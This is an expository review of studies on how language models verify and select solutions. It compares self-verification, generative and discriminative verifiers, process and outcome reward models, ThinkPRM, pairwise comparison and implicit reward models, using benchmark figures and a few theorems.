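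A more accurate generator raises the relative gain even if the verifier's error rates stay the same, so the rise also doesn't show that larger models make fewer mistakes when they check. Larger base models might also have lower error rates, but showing that would require separate measurements of how often they accept correct and wrong answers.

The trend is still useful for estimating how much of the remaining error self-checking can remove. It is weaker evidence about a model's skill at verification, especially if the trend depends on choosing the right prompt format.

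### Different checks favour different answers

Song and colleagues found low correlations between the four methods. An answer that scores well on token probability may get a poor grade when the same model reasons before grading it. We would expect the scores to mostly agree if all four methods were imperfect ways of reading a single internal estimate of whether an answer is right.

Some of this disagreement must be noise. Suppose that two methods' scores would have a correlation of 0.8 if each were averaged over many runs, but half of the variance in one method's single-run scores is random. The observed correlation would then be about 0.57, even if the other method's scores had no noise. A low correlation is therefore partly a result of using only one rationale per answer. The rest of the disagreement suggests that the methods detect different errors, which makes combining them worthwhile.

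Song and colleagues found that, over repeated rounds of self-improvement, the gap saturates faster when the model checks with token probabilities than when it checks by reasoning.

Saturation is expected when a model trains on a filter's output. The model learns to write answers that the filter accepts, so the filter gradually stops separating right answers from wrong ones. When the filter accepts nearly everything, its true-positive and false-positive rates are both close to 1 and the gain is close to zero. This could happen while many answers are still wrong. Because the methods agree so little, one method might still find errors when the gap under another is zero.

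Later work suggests that internal checking does not fully replace true labels, even with many rounds. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used logic puzzles of different sizes to test models that train on answers they have verified themselves. The largest improvements came from adding a final round of training with true labels. The difference between training with and without true labels remained on both easy puzzles (two to five people) and hard ones (six to eight). It was larger on open-ended problems, where the internal verifiers struggled to tell plausible but flawed reasoning from correct reasoning. According to the paper, this happens because self-training mostly makes a model more confident in solution paths it already has.

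### What changes with reasoning models

Song and colleagues tested base models from 2023 and 2024, which wrote short answers. Newer reasoning models write much longer solutions and often correct themselves along the way, so they may already have done some of the checking that a separate verifier would do.

Lu and colleagues' results are consistent with this idea. They used only one format, reasoning followed by "correct" or "incorrect", because Song and colleagues had found reasoning more stable than the multiple-choice format, which reads off a probability. Models from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families gained something from checking their own answers, but Qwen3 models and the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which were trained on the outputs of the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing.

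Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases that suggest self-checking, such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the two older families. They propose that a model which already checks itself while solving has little to gain from a second check. The results are consistent with this, but the four model families also differ in many other ways, and a word like "wait" does not show that the model found or fixed a mistake. A direct test would suppress self-checking in the same model and measure whether a second check then helps more.

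Lu and colleagues note that their result seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who reported larger gaps with more pre-training compute, and they point to the older models in the earlier study. The conflict is also smaller than it looks, because Lu and colleagues measure verifier gain in absolute terms, while Song and colleagues found a trend in the relative gap but not in the absolute gap.

The ceiling on absolute gains also matters here. Lu and colleagues found that post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a reasoning model, raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points on average. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones raises accuracy by 14.5 points when the generator is right 40% of the time, but by only 9.4 points when it is right 75% of the time. The ceiling cannot be the whole explanation, because post-training also made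 the models accept more of their own wrong answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate better solutions does not make it correspondingly better at checking them, even on the same task.

Results for stronger models from 2025 show why it is hard to attribute such errors to self-checking alone. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.86% of its own correct responses but only 85.09% of GPT-5's. It also found errors less often in its own responses than in other models'. Gemini may be biased towards its own answers, but its errors may also be harder to spot, since GPT-5 too found errors least often in Gemini's responses.

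### Comparing answers instead of grading them

A newer model may still be able to select among its own answers even if a single yes-or-no check yields a low gain. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two verification formats, using the same model as generator and verifier. The model grades solutions from 1 to 10, one at a time in the pointwise format and two side by side in the pairwise format.

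Each pairwise result is weighted by the difference between the two grades, with a small minimum weight, so a 9–2 win can count up to seven times as much as a 6–5 win. The system first compares every solution a few times. It then uses the remaining budget to compare solutions with similar scores, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament matches players with similar records. With 16 solutions, there are 120 possible pairs, and the largest budget is 48 comparisons.

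The clearest result on the size of the gap comes from SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue, and taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues. With the same model and patches, pointwise selection solved 28.3%, a gain of 2 points, and pairwise selection solved 33.3%, a gain of 7 points.

Other benchmarks show differences of similar size. On CodeContests, a set of 165 programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 66.1% with pointwise selection and 73.3% with pairwise selection, a difference of 12 problems. The smaller model Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 39.4% to 46.1%. GPT-OSS-20B also gained 10 points on the mathematics contest HMMT, but HMMT has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three problems.

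Singh and colleagues attribute much of the difference on code to saturated grades. In one case, four of 16 solutions were correct, but the pointwise grader gave 12 of them the maximum score and the system chose one that was too slow. A random choice among those 12 would be correct at most a third of the time. Comparing solutions side by side made it easier to tell a slow algorithm from a fast one.

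Their experiments do not fully isolate the benefit of comparison. With 48 comparisons, each of the 16 solutions gets six grades on average, while the pointwise method grades each solution once, so averaging repeated grades could account for part of the improvement. The choice of pairs also matters. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, random pairs gave 72.5% and the guided tournament gave 76.3%. Singh and colleagues also compared the formats with 64 model calls each, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% with pointwise grading and 45% with pairwise on the programming benchmarks. But the pointwise system used its extra calls to write and grade 32 solutions instead of 16. Grading the same 16 solutions several times would have been a more direct control.

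The difference remained when the model was trained to verify in each format. On CodeContests, a model trained jointly to solve problems and compare solutions scored 7.3 points higher after selection than one trained to solve problems and grade solutions one at a time. But training also changed the generator. The first model was already about 6 points more accurate before selection, so most of its advantage may have come from better solutions.

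These results limit what can be concluded from the near-zero gains Lu and colleagues found. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS-20B, itself a reasoning model, scored 40.2% with a single attempt and 63.9% when it compared its own solutions. The two studies used mostly different tasks and models, so the format of the check cannot explain the whole difference. Neither comparison includes the check that uses the probability of "Correct", which gave Qwen-2 1.5B about four times the gain of a reasoned verdict.

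## Does reasoning before the verdict make a better verifier?

Verifiers trained to write out their checking before giving a verdict usually select better answers than verifiers that output a score immediately. The advantage is most consistent when they give a single verdict on the whole solution. Asking them for a verdict on every step works well in mathematics but has given mixed results in other subjects. Without training in verification, a model may do worse when it reasons first. In Song and colleagues' experiments, Qwen-2 1.5B, which had no such training, selected better among its own answers when it gave a probability immediately.

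### How much the rationale adds in mathematics

The claim goes back to Zhang and colleagues, whose headline result is on GSM8K. Gemini 1.0 Pro solves 73% of the test problems in one attempt (Pass@1), and 93.4% when a 9-billion-parameter verifier that writes rationales picks from 16 of its solutions. This 20-point rise is the total gain from selecting with the verifier. Writing rationales accounts for only part of it, because a discriminative verifier also raises accuracy above Pass@1.

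Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, separate the two amounts. Both verifiers had trained only on grade-school mathematics. The last column, calculated from the others, is the reasoning verifier's advantage divided by the errors that the discriminative verifier leaves.

| MMLU subject | Pass@1 | Discriminative verifier | Reasoning verifier | Advantage (points) | Share of remaining errors |
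|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 1.3 | 5% |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 3.1 | 7% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 3.5 | 7% |

The discriminative verifier alone achieves most of the gain in every subject. In high-school mathematics, it adds 22.6 points to Pass@1, and the reasoning verifier adds 1.3 more.

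Zhang and colleagues point out that the advantage is larger in harder subjects. But there are also more errors to fix in those subjects, and the advantage hardly changes as a share of those errors. The trend is also uncertain because MMLU has only 100 test questions each in college mathematics and abstract algebra, so a three-point difference is about three questions.

The advantage looks larger on MATH, again with verifiers trained only on grade-school problems. Best-of-32 with the reasoning verifier raises accuracy from 28% to 44.6%. The reasoning verifier also matches the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 accuracy with only five solutions, 6.4 times fewer. That count excludes the 32 rationales it writes for each solution.

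This saving is smaller when the verifier's scores weight a vote over final answers than when they select the best of N solutions. With the weighted vote, the reasoning verifier needs only 2.5 times fewer solutions to match the discriminative verifier. Voting presumably corrects some of the discriminative verifier's mistakes, which leaves fewer for the rationale to correct.

The verifier that answers "Yes" or "No" directly, without a rationale, does about as well as the discriminative one, which suggests that the reasoning verifier's advantage comes from its rationales. However, adding rationales also changes the training data, since every example contains an explanation as well as a label, and each of the reasoning verifier's scores is an average over 32 rationales.

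On college mathematics, the generative verifier beat the discriminative one even with a single rationale, so averaging does not fully explain its advantage. The effect of the richer training text is harder to separate from the effect of reasoning, because a verifier cannot learn to write rationales without examples of them.

Zhang and colleagues used two string-manipulation tasks to show what a rationale can do under ideal conditions: joining the last letters of the words in a list, and sorting a list alphabetically. They trained 2-billion-parameter verifiers on lists of two to four words and tested them on lists of five or six. A program wrote the training rationales, which split each check into small questions, such as whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob".

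Average accuracy on the two tasks rose from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect selector would reach with the same solutions. A longer list requires more of these small checks, and a discriminative verifier has to do them all in one forward pass, though few real problems split so neatly into independent checks.

On MATH, verifiers with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters also did better when they wrote rationales. All three are small models, and the discriminative verifiers improved with size too.

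### Four verifiers built from the same models

Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers that judge a solution as a whole, mainly on mathematics. Lee and colleagues extended the comparison to process verifiers, which judge each step, and to more subjects outside mathematics. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both outcome and process verifiers from the same base models.

Both types of generative verifier receive a prompt to check the solution step by step. The process verifier must commit to a verdict at every step, while the outcome verifier can flag a possible error, return to it later and give its verdict at the end.

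For mathematics, Lee and colleagues trained all four on PRM800K, a collection of solutions with human labels for each step. The base models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The verifiers chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem, all written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both generative types beat both discriminative types, and the generative outcome verifier was slightly ahead of the generative process verifier. Among the discriminative types, the process verifier did better. With the smaller base model, the discriminative outcome verifier did worse than a majority vote.

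The results changed on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options and 14 subject areas, from law and psychology to physics and engineering. Lee and colleagues trained the verifiers on questions from all 14 areas, using a 14-billion-parameter base model, and tested them on 2,063 other questions. Five models generated the answers. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy in percent.

| Generator | Pass@1 | Discriminative outcome | Discriminative process | Generative outcome | Generative process | Pass@16 |
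|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative outcome verifier is best for every generator, beating the discriminative outcome verifier by 2.1 to 5.0 points. With solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, switching from the discriminative to the generative verifier raises the selection gain from 14.7 to 19.7 points and lowers the selection shortfall from 21.0 to 15.9. The questions, the solutions and the verifier's base model stay the same, so about five points of the measured gap depend on the verifier's type and training.

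For solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, majority voting reaches 72.0%. The discriminative outcome verifier adds almost nothing to this, while the generative outcome verifier adds four points, even though its base model has only a fifth as many parameters as the generator. Someone who tested only the discriminative verifier might conclude that a verifier this small can't help a much larger generator.

Written reasoning does not help as much when the verifier must judge every step. The generative process verifier scores about half a point lower than its discriminative counterpart for three generators and about one point higher for the other two.

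Lee and colleagues conclude that the generative process verifier is not competitive, but their figures support this better when there are few solutions to choose from. With two or four solutions, it comes last for all five generators. With 16, it comes second for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. This may be because the verifier rejects many correct solutions over a single doubtful step. Such mistakes matter less as the number of solutions grows, as in Stroebl and colleagues' argument about false negatives.

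The generative outcome verifier also led when Lee and colleagues built the verifiers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from Qwen3-8B. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain why the process verifiers were weaker, because changing the learning rate or the number of trainable parameters moved the generative process verifier's best-of-16 accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Lee and colleagues then applied the verifiers to three other benchmarks without further training. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the generative outcome verifier was again the best. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, and LEXam, a collection of law exams, both generative types clearly beat both discriminative types. These two tests used solutions from only two generators, because the others performed too badly on them. Still, relative to the discriminative verifiers, the generative process verifier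 did much better on these two tests than on MMLU-Pro, where all four types had trained on the subjects tested.

### Why judging every step can go wrong

Small errors accumulate when a verifier judges a solution step by step. Suppose it correctly accepts 98% of sound steps, independently of one another, and accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. It will then accept about 90% of flawless solutions with five steps, 82% of those with ten and only 55% of those with thirty, even though its accuracy on each step is the same.

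Lee and colleagues formalize this in three theorems about how a verifier's error depends on T, the number of steps. They treat both the true probability that a solution is correct and the process verifier's estimate of it as products of step probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the errors in the logarithms add up across steps.

Let σ² be a lower limit on the average variance of these errors. Errors in nearby steps may partly cancel, so the theorem allows negative correlation between steps up to k positions apart, with a covariance no lower than −ρ. Then, for a discriminative process verifier,

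average squared log-error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

The theorem requires σ² to be larger than 2kρ, so cancellation cannot remove all of the error, and the lower bound grows in proportion to the length of the solution. A generative process verifier also has randomness from sampling its rationale. If this adds at least τ² of variance per step, the bound becomes (σ² + τ² − 2kρ) · T. Under one further assumption, the error still grows with length even when the verifier averages over many rationales.

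For outcome verifiers, the corresponding theorem gives an upper bound that does not depend on T. But this follows almost directly from assuming that the variance of an outcome verifier's error has a limit independent of length, and long solutions could well be harder to judge as a whole too. The theorems explain how step errors can add up, but experiments are needed to determine whether outcome verifiers avoid the problem.

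Lee and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro solutions into eight groups by length, with one or two steps in the shortest group and 14 to 162 in the longest. They measured how well each verifier classified solutions as correct or incorrect using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) with recall (the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts). As solutions got longer, both process verifiers got considerably worse relative to the outcome verifiers.

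For each verifier, they also correlated the average number of steps in a subject area with the improvement over a majority vote.

| Verifier | Correlation between solution length and improvement |
|---|---|
| Generative outcome | 0.399 |
| Discriminative outcome | 0.316 |
| Discriminative process | −0.058 |
| Generative process | −0.608 |

With 14 subject areas, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Only the generative process verifier's correlation, −0.608, does. The theorem for discriminative process verifiers predicts a similar decline, but their correlation of −0.058 shows practically none.

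The filter that selected the generative process verifier's training rationales removed many long solutions, so that verifier trained on fewer of them than the other three did. This may have contributed to its decline, along with accumulating errors.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Process verifiers have a different problem because they reject a solution at its first wrong step, even if it later recovers from the error. Reasoning models often write solutions that recover in this way.

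Lee and colleagues tested all four types of verifier on the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and both process verifiers did particularly badly. Going from a 1.5-billion-parameter to a 7-billion-parameter base model improved the outcome verifiers but made the process verifiers worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger model more closely follows the rule implied by its training, that nothing after an error can be right.

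In the mathematics experiments, Lee and colleagues labelled a training solution as correct for the outcome verifiers only if every step was correct, a stricter standard that the human step labels made possible. A solution that recovered from a mistake would therefore have counted as incorrect for all four types of verifier. The outcome verifiers still accepted more of the recovered solutions, so the labels alone do not explain the difference. This suggests that the format also matters, since an outcome verifier can assess the whole solution before it gives a verdict.

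Every solution in the recovery test has a correct final answer, so a verifier that accepted everything would get a perfect score. An outcome verifier could also do well by remembering the answers to familiar problems and ignoring the reasoning.

A second experiment addresses both concerns. Lee and colleagues kept the last step of each recovered solution, which contains the answer, and replaced all the earlier steps with ones from other solutions. A verifier that accepted everything, or used only the answer, would have scored the same as before. The outcome verifiers' scores fell significantly, and fell further with the 7-billion-parameter model than with the smaller one.

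The outcome verifiers therefore use the intermediate steps, but it is less clear how. Steps from another solution will often be unrelated to the problem, and a verifier could reject the resulting solution for that reason without checking any of the reasoning. The experiment does not show that a verifier detects the original mistake and its correction.

A training example from law shows how a rationale with one final verdict can lead to accepting a solution despite a flawed step. The question is whether a shopper has a legal duty to warn a stranger about a falling display case. The candidate solution rejects the option that a Good Samaritan law requires her to act, with the explanation that such laws protect people who fail to help. The rationale includes the correction that these laws typically protect people who do help, but it still marks the rejection of that option as correct and ends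 by accepting the solution. A strict process verifier would have to reject the solution for the faulty explanation, even though the final answer is right.

### ThinkPRM, a process verifier that does well

Lee and colleagues took the design of their generative process verifier from earlier work, which had much better results. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) take models that can already write long chains of reasoning and train them briefly to check solutions. They call the resulting verifier ThinkPRM.

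ThinkPRM was trained on 1,000 rationales that the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote when prompted to check solutions from PRM800K. All of the rationales kept for training matched the human label on every step, and together they use about 8,000 step labels. ThinkPRM outperforms a discriminative process verifier trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K, which has 712,000 step labels from 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM therefore used about 1% of the labels.

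| Test | Size | ThinkPRM's lead over the discriminative process verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, classifying solutions | two subsets of 1,000 | up to 8 F1 points |
| MATH-500, best-of-N | 100 problems | equal or better at every number of samples |
| MATH-500, guided search | 100 problems | about 5 points |
| GPQA-Diamond, physics only | 86 questions | 8 points |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 200 problems | 4.5 points |

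In guided search, the verifier scores partial solutions and the system continues only the most promising ones. The physics and programming tests matter most for the comparison with Lee and colleagues, because both verifiers had trained only on mathematics. ThinkPRM's lead in those tests is about seven physics questions and nine programming problems. It helped mostly on the harder problems in MATH-500 and physics, where the discriminative verifier did poorly.

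More reasoning also helped ThinkPRM. On 200 olympiad-level problems, Khalifa and colleagues added phrases such as "Let me double check" after its first check to make it keep reasoning. Its F1 score rose to 15 points above the discriminative verifier's. When they did the same with a model that hadn't been trained for verification, performance fell after 16,000 tokens. Averaging four separate rationales improved ThinkPRM's selection of solutions on MATH-500, but averaging eight was hardly better.

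Being able to reason at length is not enough to make a model a good verifier. Without ThinkPRM's training, the 1.5-billion-parameter base model gave no usable verdict in more than half of its attempts on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. It often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, or tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. After training, 1% to 2% of its outputs were unusable, and its F1 score on one of the two parts rose from 5.0 to 76.3.

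The 14-billion-parameter model had fewer such failures to begin with, and its score rose from 72.8 to 87.3. Its accurate rationales were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long. Some of ThinkPRM's advantage over an untrained judge therefore comes from reaching a verdict more often.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried different prompts on untrained models. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.6 and 55.5 on the two parts of ProcessBench when asked for one verdict on the whole solution, but only 40.1 and 36.6, barely above random guessing, when asked for a verdict on every step. However, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better with step verdicts.

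### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies find that a process verifier is better at selecting solutions in mathematics when it writes a rationale. They disagree about other subjects. Khalifa and colleagues report that a verifier that writes a rationale outperforms a discriminative process verifier by 8 and 4.5 points, whereas the other study finds differences of about −0.7 to 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro.

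The most likely reason is the discriminative verifiers' training data. In the ThinkPRM study, the discriminative verifier was trained only on mathematics, then tested on physics and code. On MMLU-Pro, the discriminative verifier had been trained on questions from every subject in the test. When Lee and colleagues tested their verifiers on the medical and legal benchmarks without further training, the generative process verifier beat the discriminative ones, in line with the ThinkPRM results.

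A model that writes a rationale can draw on knowledge and reasoning skills from its earlier training, while a discriminative verifier depends more on having seen similar solutions. Too much specialised training may weaken this advantage. Khalifa and colleagues found that increasing ThinkPRM's training set from 1,000 to 65,000 mathematical rationales improved its results on MATH-500 but somewhat lowered its results outside mathematics.

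The quality of the step labels differed too. ThinkPRM learned from human labels, while a language model produced the labels for MMLU-Pro. Most of the best-of-N experiments with ThinkPRM also chose answers by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores, whereas Lee and colleagues picked the solution with the highest score. A vote may hide some of the mistakes a process verifier makes on individual solutions.

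In the ThinkPRM study, training rationales that matched the human label on every step produced a better verifier than rationales that matched only the correctness of the final answer, even though there were about twice as many of the latter. This does not show that outcome verifiers are worse, because both versions of the verifier gave a verdict on every step. The experiment compared ways of choosing training data. Khalifa and colleagues did not train a verifier that reasons freely and gives one verdict, the type that did best on MMLU-Pro.

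Khalifa and colleagues' observations do support part of Lee and colleagues' explanation. After ThinkPRM marks a step as incorrect, it is more likely to mark the following steps as incorrect. They call this step label interference. The model generates each verdict with its earlier ones in context, so one mistaken rejection can influence every later judgment, including the final verdict that determines the score.

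## How much of a verifier's advantage comes from its training?

Verifiers of the same form can perform very differently. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had many verifiers choose from the same 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. Five process reward models, which all output only numbers, reached between 31.0% and 70.2% accuracy. The paper's separate experiment on revising solutions implies that a single solution was right about 47% of the time, so the selection gain ranged from about −16 to +23 points. By comparison, Lee and colleagues found differences of 2.1 to 5.0 points between generative and discriminative outcome verifiers.

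The five models also have different base models, so training does not account for the whole spread. Experiments that keep more factors fixed give a better estimate of how much training contributes.

### A trained verifier against a larger prompted one

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters to write rationales, and compared them with a more capable model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to act as a judge. Each model wrote 32 rationales per solution. On GSM8K, all three fine-tuned verifiers selected better solutions than Gemini did.

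This was possible because Gemma learned from better rationales than Gemini 1.0 Pro could write unaided. Gemini wrote those rationales, but its prompt included a reference solution, which could be any model-written solution with the correct final answer. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the rationales with the right verdict. Gemma was not given the reference solutions.

Gemma's lead probably comes from more than its training. Gemini's yes-or-no verdicts produce more ties than Gemma's averaged probabilities. Gemini was also judging its own solutions, and models can be worse at spotting their own errors.

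### What makes a good training rationale

Keeping only rationales with the right verdict is a weak filter, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Suppose a model finds the real reason why a solution is right or wrong in 40% of cases and guesses in the rest. The filter keeps all the sound rationales and half of the guesses, so only 57% of the surviving rationales are sound. If seeing a reference solution raises the 40% to 80%, then 89% of the surviving rationales are sound. Zhang and colleagues found that training on rationales written with access to a reference solution produced a significantly better verifier.

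On GSM8K, training a 7-billion-parameter verifier on several rationales per solution also improved both its classification of single solutions and its best-of-N selection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that using several rationales stops the model from learning the errors in any one of them. The extra rationales also give the model more text to learn from, which could explain part of the improvement.

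Adding correct solutions to the training data also improved the verifiers on every task, whether or not they wrote rationales, but adding too many made verification worse. Training a generator on verification rationales as well as solutions raised its Pass@N. This improvement was larger on the string-manipulation tasks, where the rationales were error-free, than on GSM8K.

The gap is harder to measure when one model both generates and verifies, because training it to verify can raise Pass@K as well as selection accuracy. The shortfall between the two could then stay the same, or even grow, although the verifier has improved.

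### Narrow training data and wrong labels

The amount of training data matters more for discriminative verifiers than for generative ones. Lee and colleagues retrained all four of their verifier types on one MMLU-Pro subject at a time, tested them on that subject, and compared them with verifiers trained on all 14 subjects. Both discriminative types did much worse after training on a single subject, and the outcome version lost slightly more. The generative types lost only a little, and in some subjects they improved.

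A study with training data from one subject will therefore tend to find a larger advantage for generative verifiers than a study with plenty of data from many subjects. A single subject also provides far fewer examples, so it is less clear whether variety or quantity matters more. Lee and colleagues favour quantity, arguing that discriminative verifiers need more examples.

Wrong labels also affect the types of verifier differently. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step. On GSM8K, the discriminative process verifier was highly sensitive to this noise, and the generative one was more robust. Lee and colleagues point to earlier reports that random label noise can act as a regulariser, discouraging a model from fitting its training data too closely. The filter may also help if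 the labels are flipped before filtering, because a sensible rationale will usually contradict a flipped label and the filter will then discard that rationale.

The same filter discards more rationales when solutions are long, because a rationale for the generative process verifier must agree with every step label up to the first error. Suppose the model that writes the rationales agrees with each label 95% of the time, independently. Then 77% of its rationales for flawless five-step solutions survive, but only 21% of those for flawless thirty-step solutions. For the generative outcome verifier, only the final verdict has to match.

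On MMLU-Pro, where a language model labeled the steps, 171,780 rationales remained for the outcome verifier and 94,156 for the process verifier. In mathematics, with human labels, the numbers were almost equal, at 34,286 and 35,666.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on solution length with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average change in length per solution needed to make the lengths in one set match those in another. The table gives this distance between each training set and the test set.

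| Training set | MMLU-Pro | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.202 | 2.760 |
| Generative outcome verifier | 0.532 | 2.430 |
| Generative process verifier | 3.083 | 1.600 |

Filtering brought the process verifier's training set closer to the test set in mathematics but moved it much further away on MMLU-Pro. Across the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, the generative process verifier tended to improve less over majority voting where this distance was larger, with a correlation of −0.625. The correlations for the other three verifier types were weak.

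That does not establish that the missing long solutions caused the weak results. The correlation with solution length itself was almost as strong, and accumulating step errors would produce a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues tried to repair the training set by having Gemini 2.0 Flash refine the labels and, separately, by relaxing the filter. More rationales remained, but the distance hardly fell and selection did not improve. A convincing test would need a training set that restores the long solutions.

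Their abstract attributes the generative process verifier's weakness to noisy step labels. The noise experiment gives little direct support for this, since that verifier performed well despite flipped labels. Noisy labels may still hurt it indirectly, because they determine which rationales pass the filter.

### The same data and model, with a different score

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, kept the language model, the training data and the loss the same and changed only how they calculated the score. One version uses an ordinary scoring head. The other, called an implicit reward model, scores a response by how much more probable it has become during training:

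r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The formula uses the probability of the whole response y, whereas a generative verifier uses the probability of a verdict such as "Yes".

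Razin and colleagues trained both versions from six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version ranked the better response first. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Chat responses, reworded or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
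| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The scoring head generalises better to new wording but not to new subjects. After training on chat, it was about ten points worse on mathematics and code.

The explanation for its advantage lies in what a training step changes. A scoring head multiplies the model's hidden representation h, the list of numbers at the last token, by a set of weights. Suppose training updates only those weights. One step on a better response y⁺ and a worse response y⁻ to a prompt x then changes the score of some new response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

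η · g · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

where η is the size of the step, g is a positive number, and the angle brackets measure how well two lists of numbers line up. The score rises if the new response has a representation more like the better response's than the worse one's. Because these representations capture meaning, the two responses need not share any words.

An implicit reward model can raise a response's score only by making the response's exact tokens more probable. Because probabilities sum to one, other tokens become less probable, including ones that would have expressed the same thing. The formula for how a training update changes a new response's score compares every token in that response with every token in the training responses. When the tokens differ, similarity in their meaning can push the score in the wrong direction.

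Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, then trained both the scoring head and the implicit reward model to rank agreement higher. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scoring head was right every time, but the implicit reward model was right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, so training had made the implicit reward model rank the paraphrased disagreements higher.

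### Learning to verify without learning to generate

Some researchers had suggested another reason why implicit reward models do worse. Raising the reward of a correct solution also raises the probability that the model generates it, so the model seems to need to learn to generate correct solutions in order to recognise them. This would put it at a disadvantage on tasks where generating is harder than verifying.

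Razin and colleagues prove that it need not learn to generate. An implicit reward model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one, even if its total probability of producing a correct response satisfies

π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) · exp(δ/β)

The proof constructs such a model from π_ref by multiplying the probability of each correct response by exp(δ/β), leaving the incorrect ones unchanged, and then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling shifts all rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so the reward of each correct response is exactly δ higher than that of any incorrect one.

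With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the multiplier is about 7.4. If the original model had a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct response, the new one has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a billion, yet it ranks every pair correctly. The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it.

Razin and colleagues addressed that second question with an experiment on Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is widely believed to be hard in general. They trained both versions from Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model, on graphs that each contain a Hamiltonian cycle. The better response in each pair listed the points in an order that forms such a cycle, and the worse response listed them in an order that doesn't.

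On new graphs, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the scoring head 98.0%. The implicit reward model generated no correct cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

Comparing accuracy at verifying with accuracy at generating would show an enormous gap here. But if the same model selected among its own samples, both the selection gain and the selection shortfall would be zero, because none of the samples would be correct.

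Generative verifiers that answer "Yes" or "No" directly do not share the weakness of implicit reward models. Razin and colleagues repeated their analysis for these verifiers and found that training changes the probability of "Yes" mainly through the hidden representations, as it does with a scoring head, which uses a similar calculation. Their experiments supported the same conclusion.

The answer is less certain for verifiers that write a rationale. The analysis allows the input to contain a rationale but treats that text as given. Training a verifier to write rationales raises the probability of particular tokens, so the rationale could be sensitive to wording even if the final "Yes" is not. However, Zhang and colleagues found that their generative verifiers beat a verifier trained with DPO, an implicit reward model.

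### Rewarding correct verdicts

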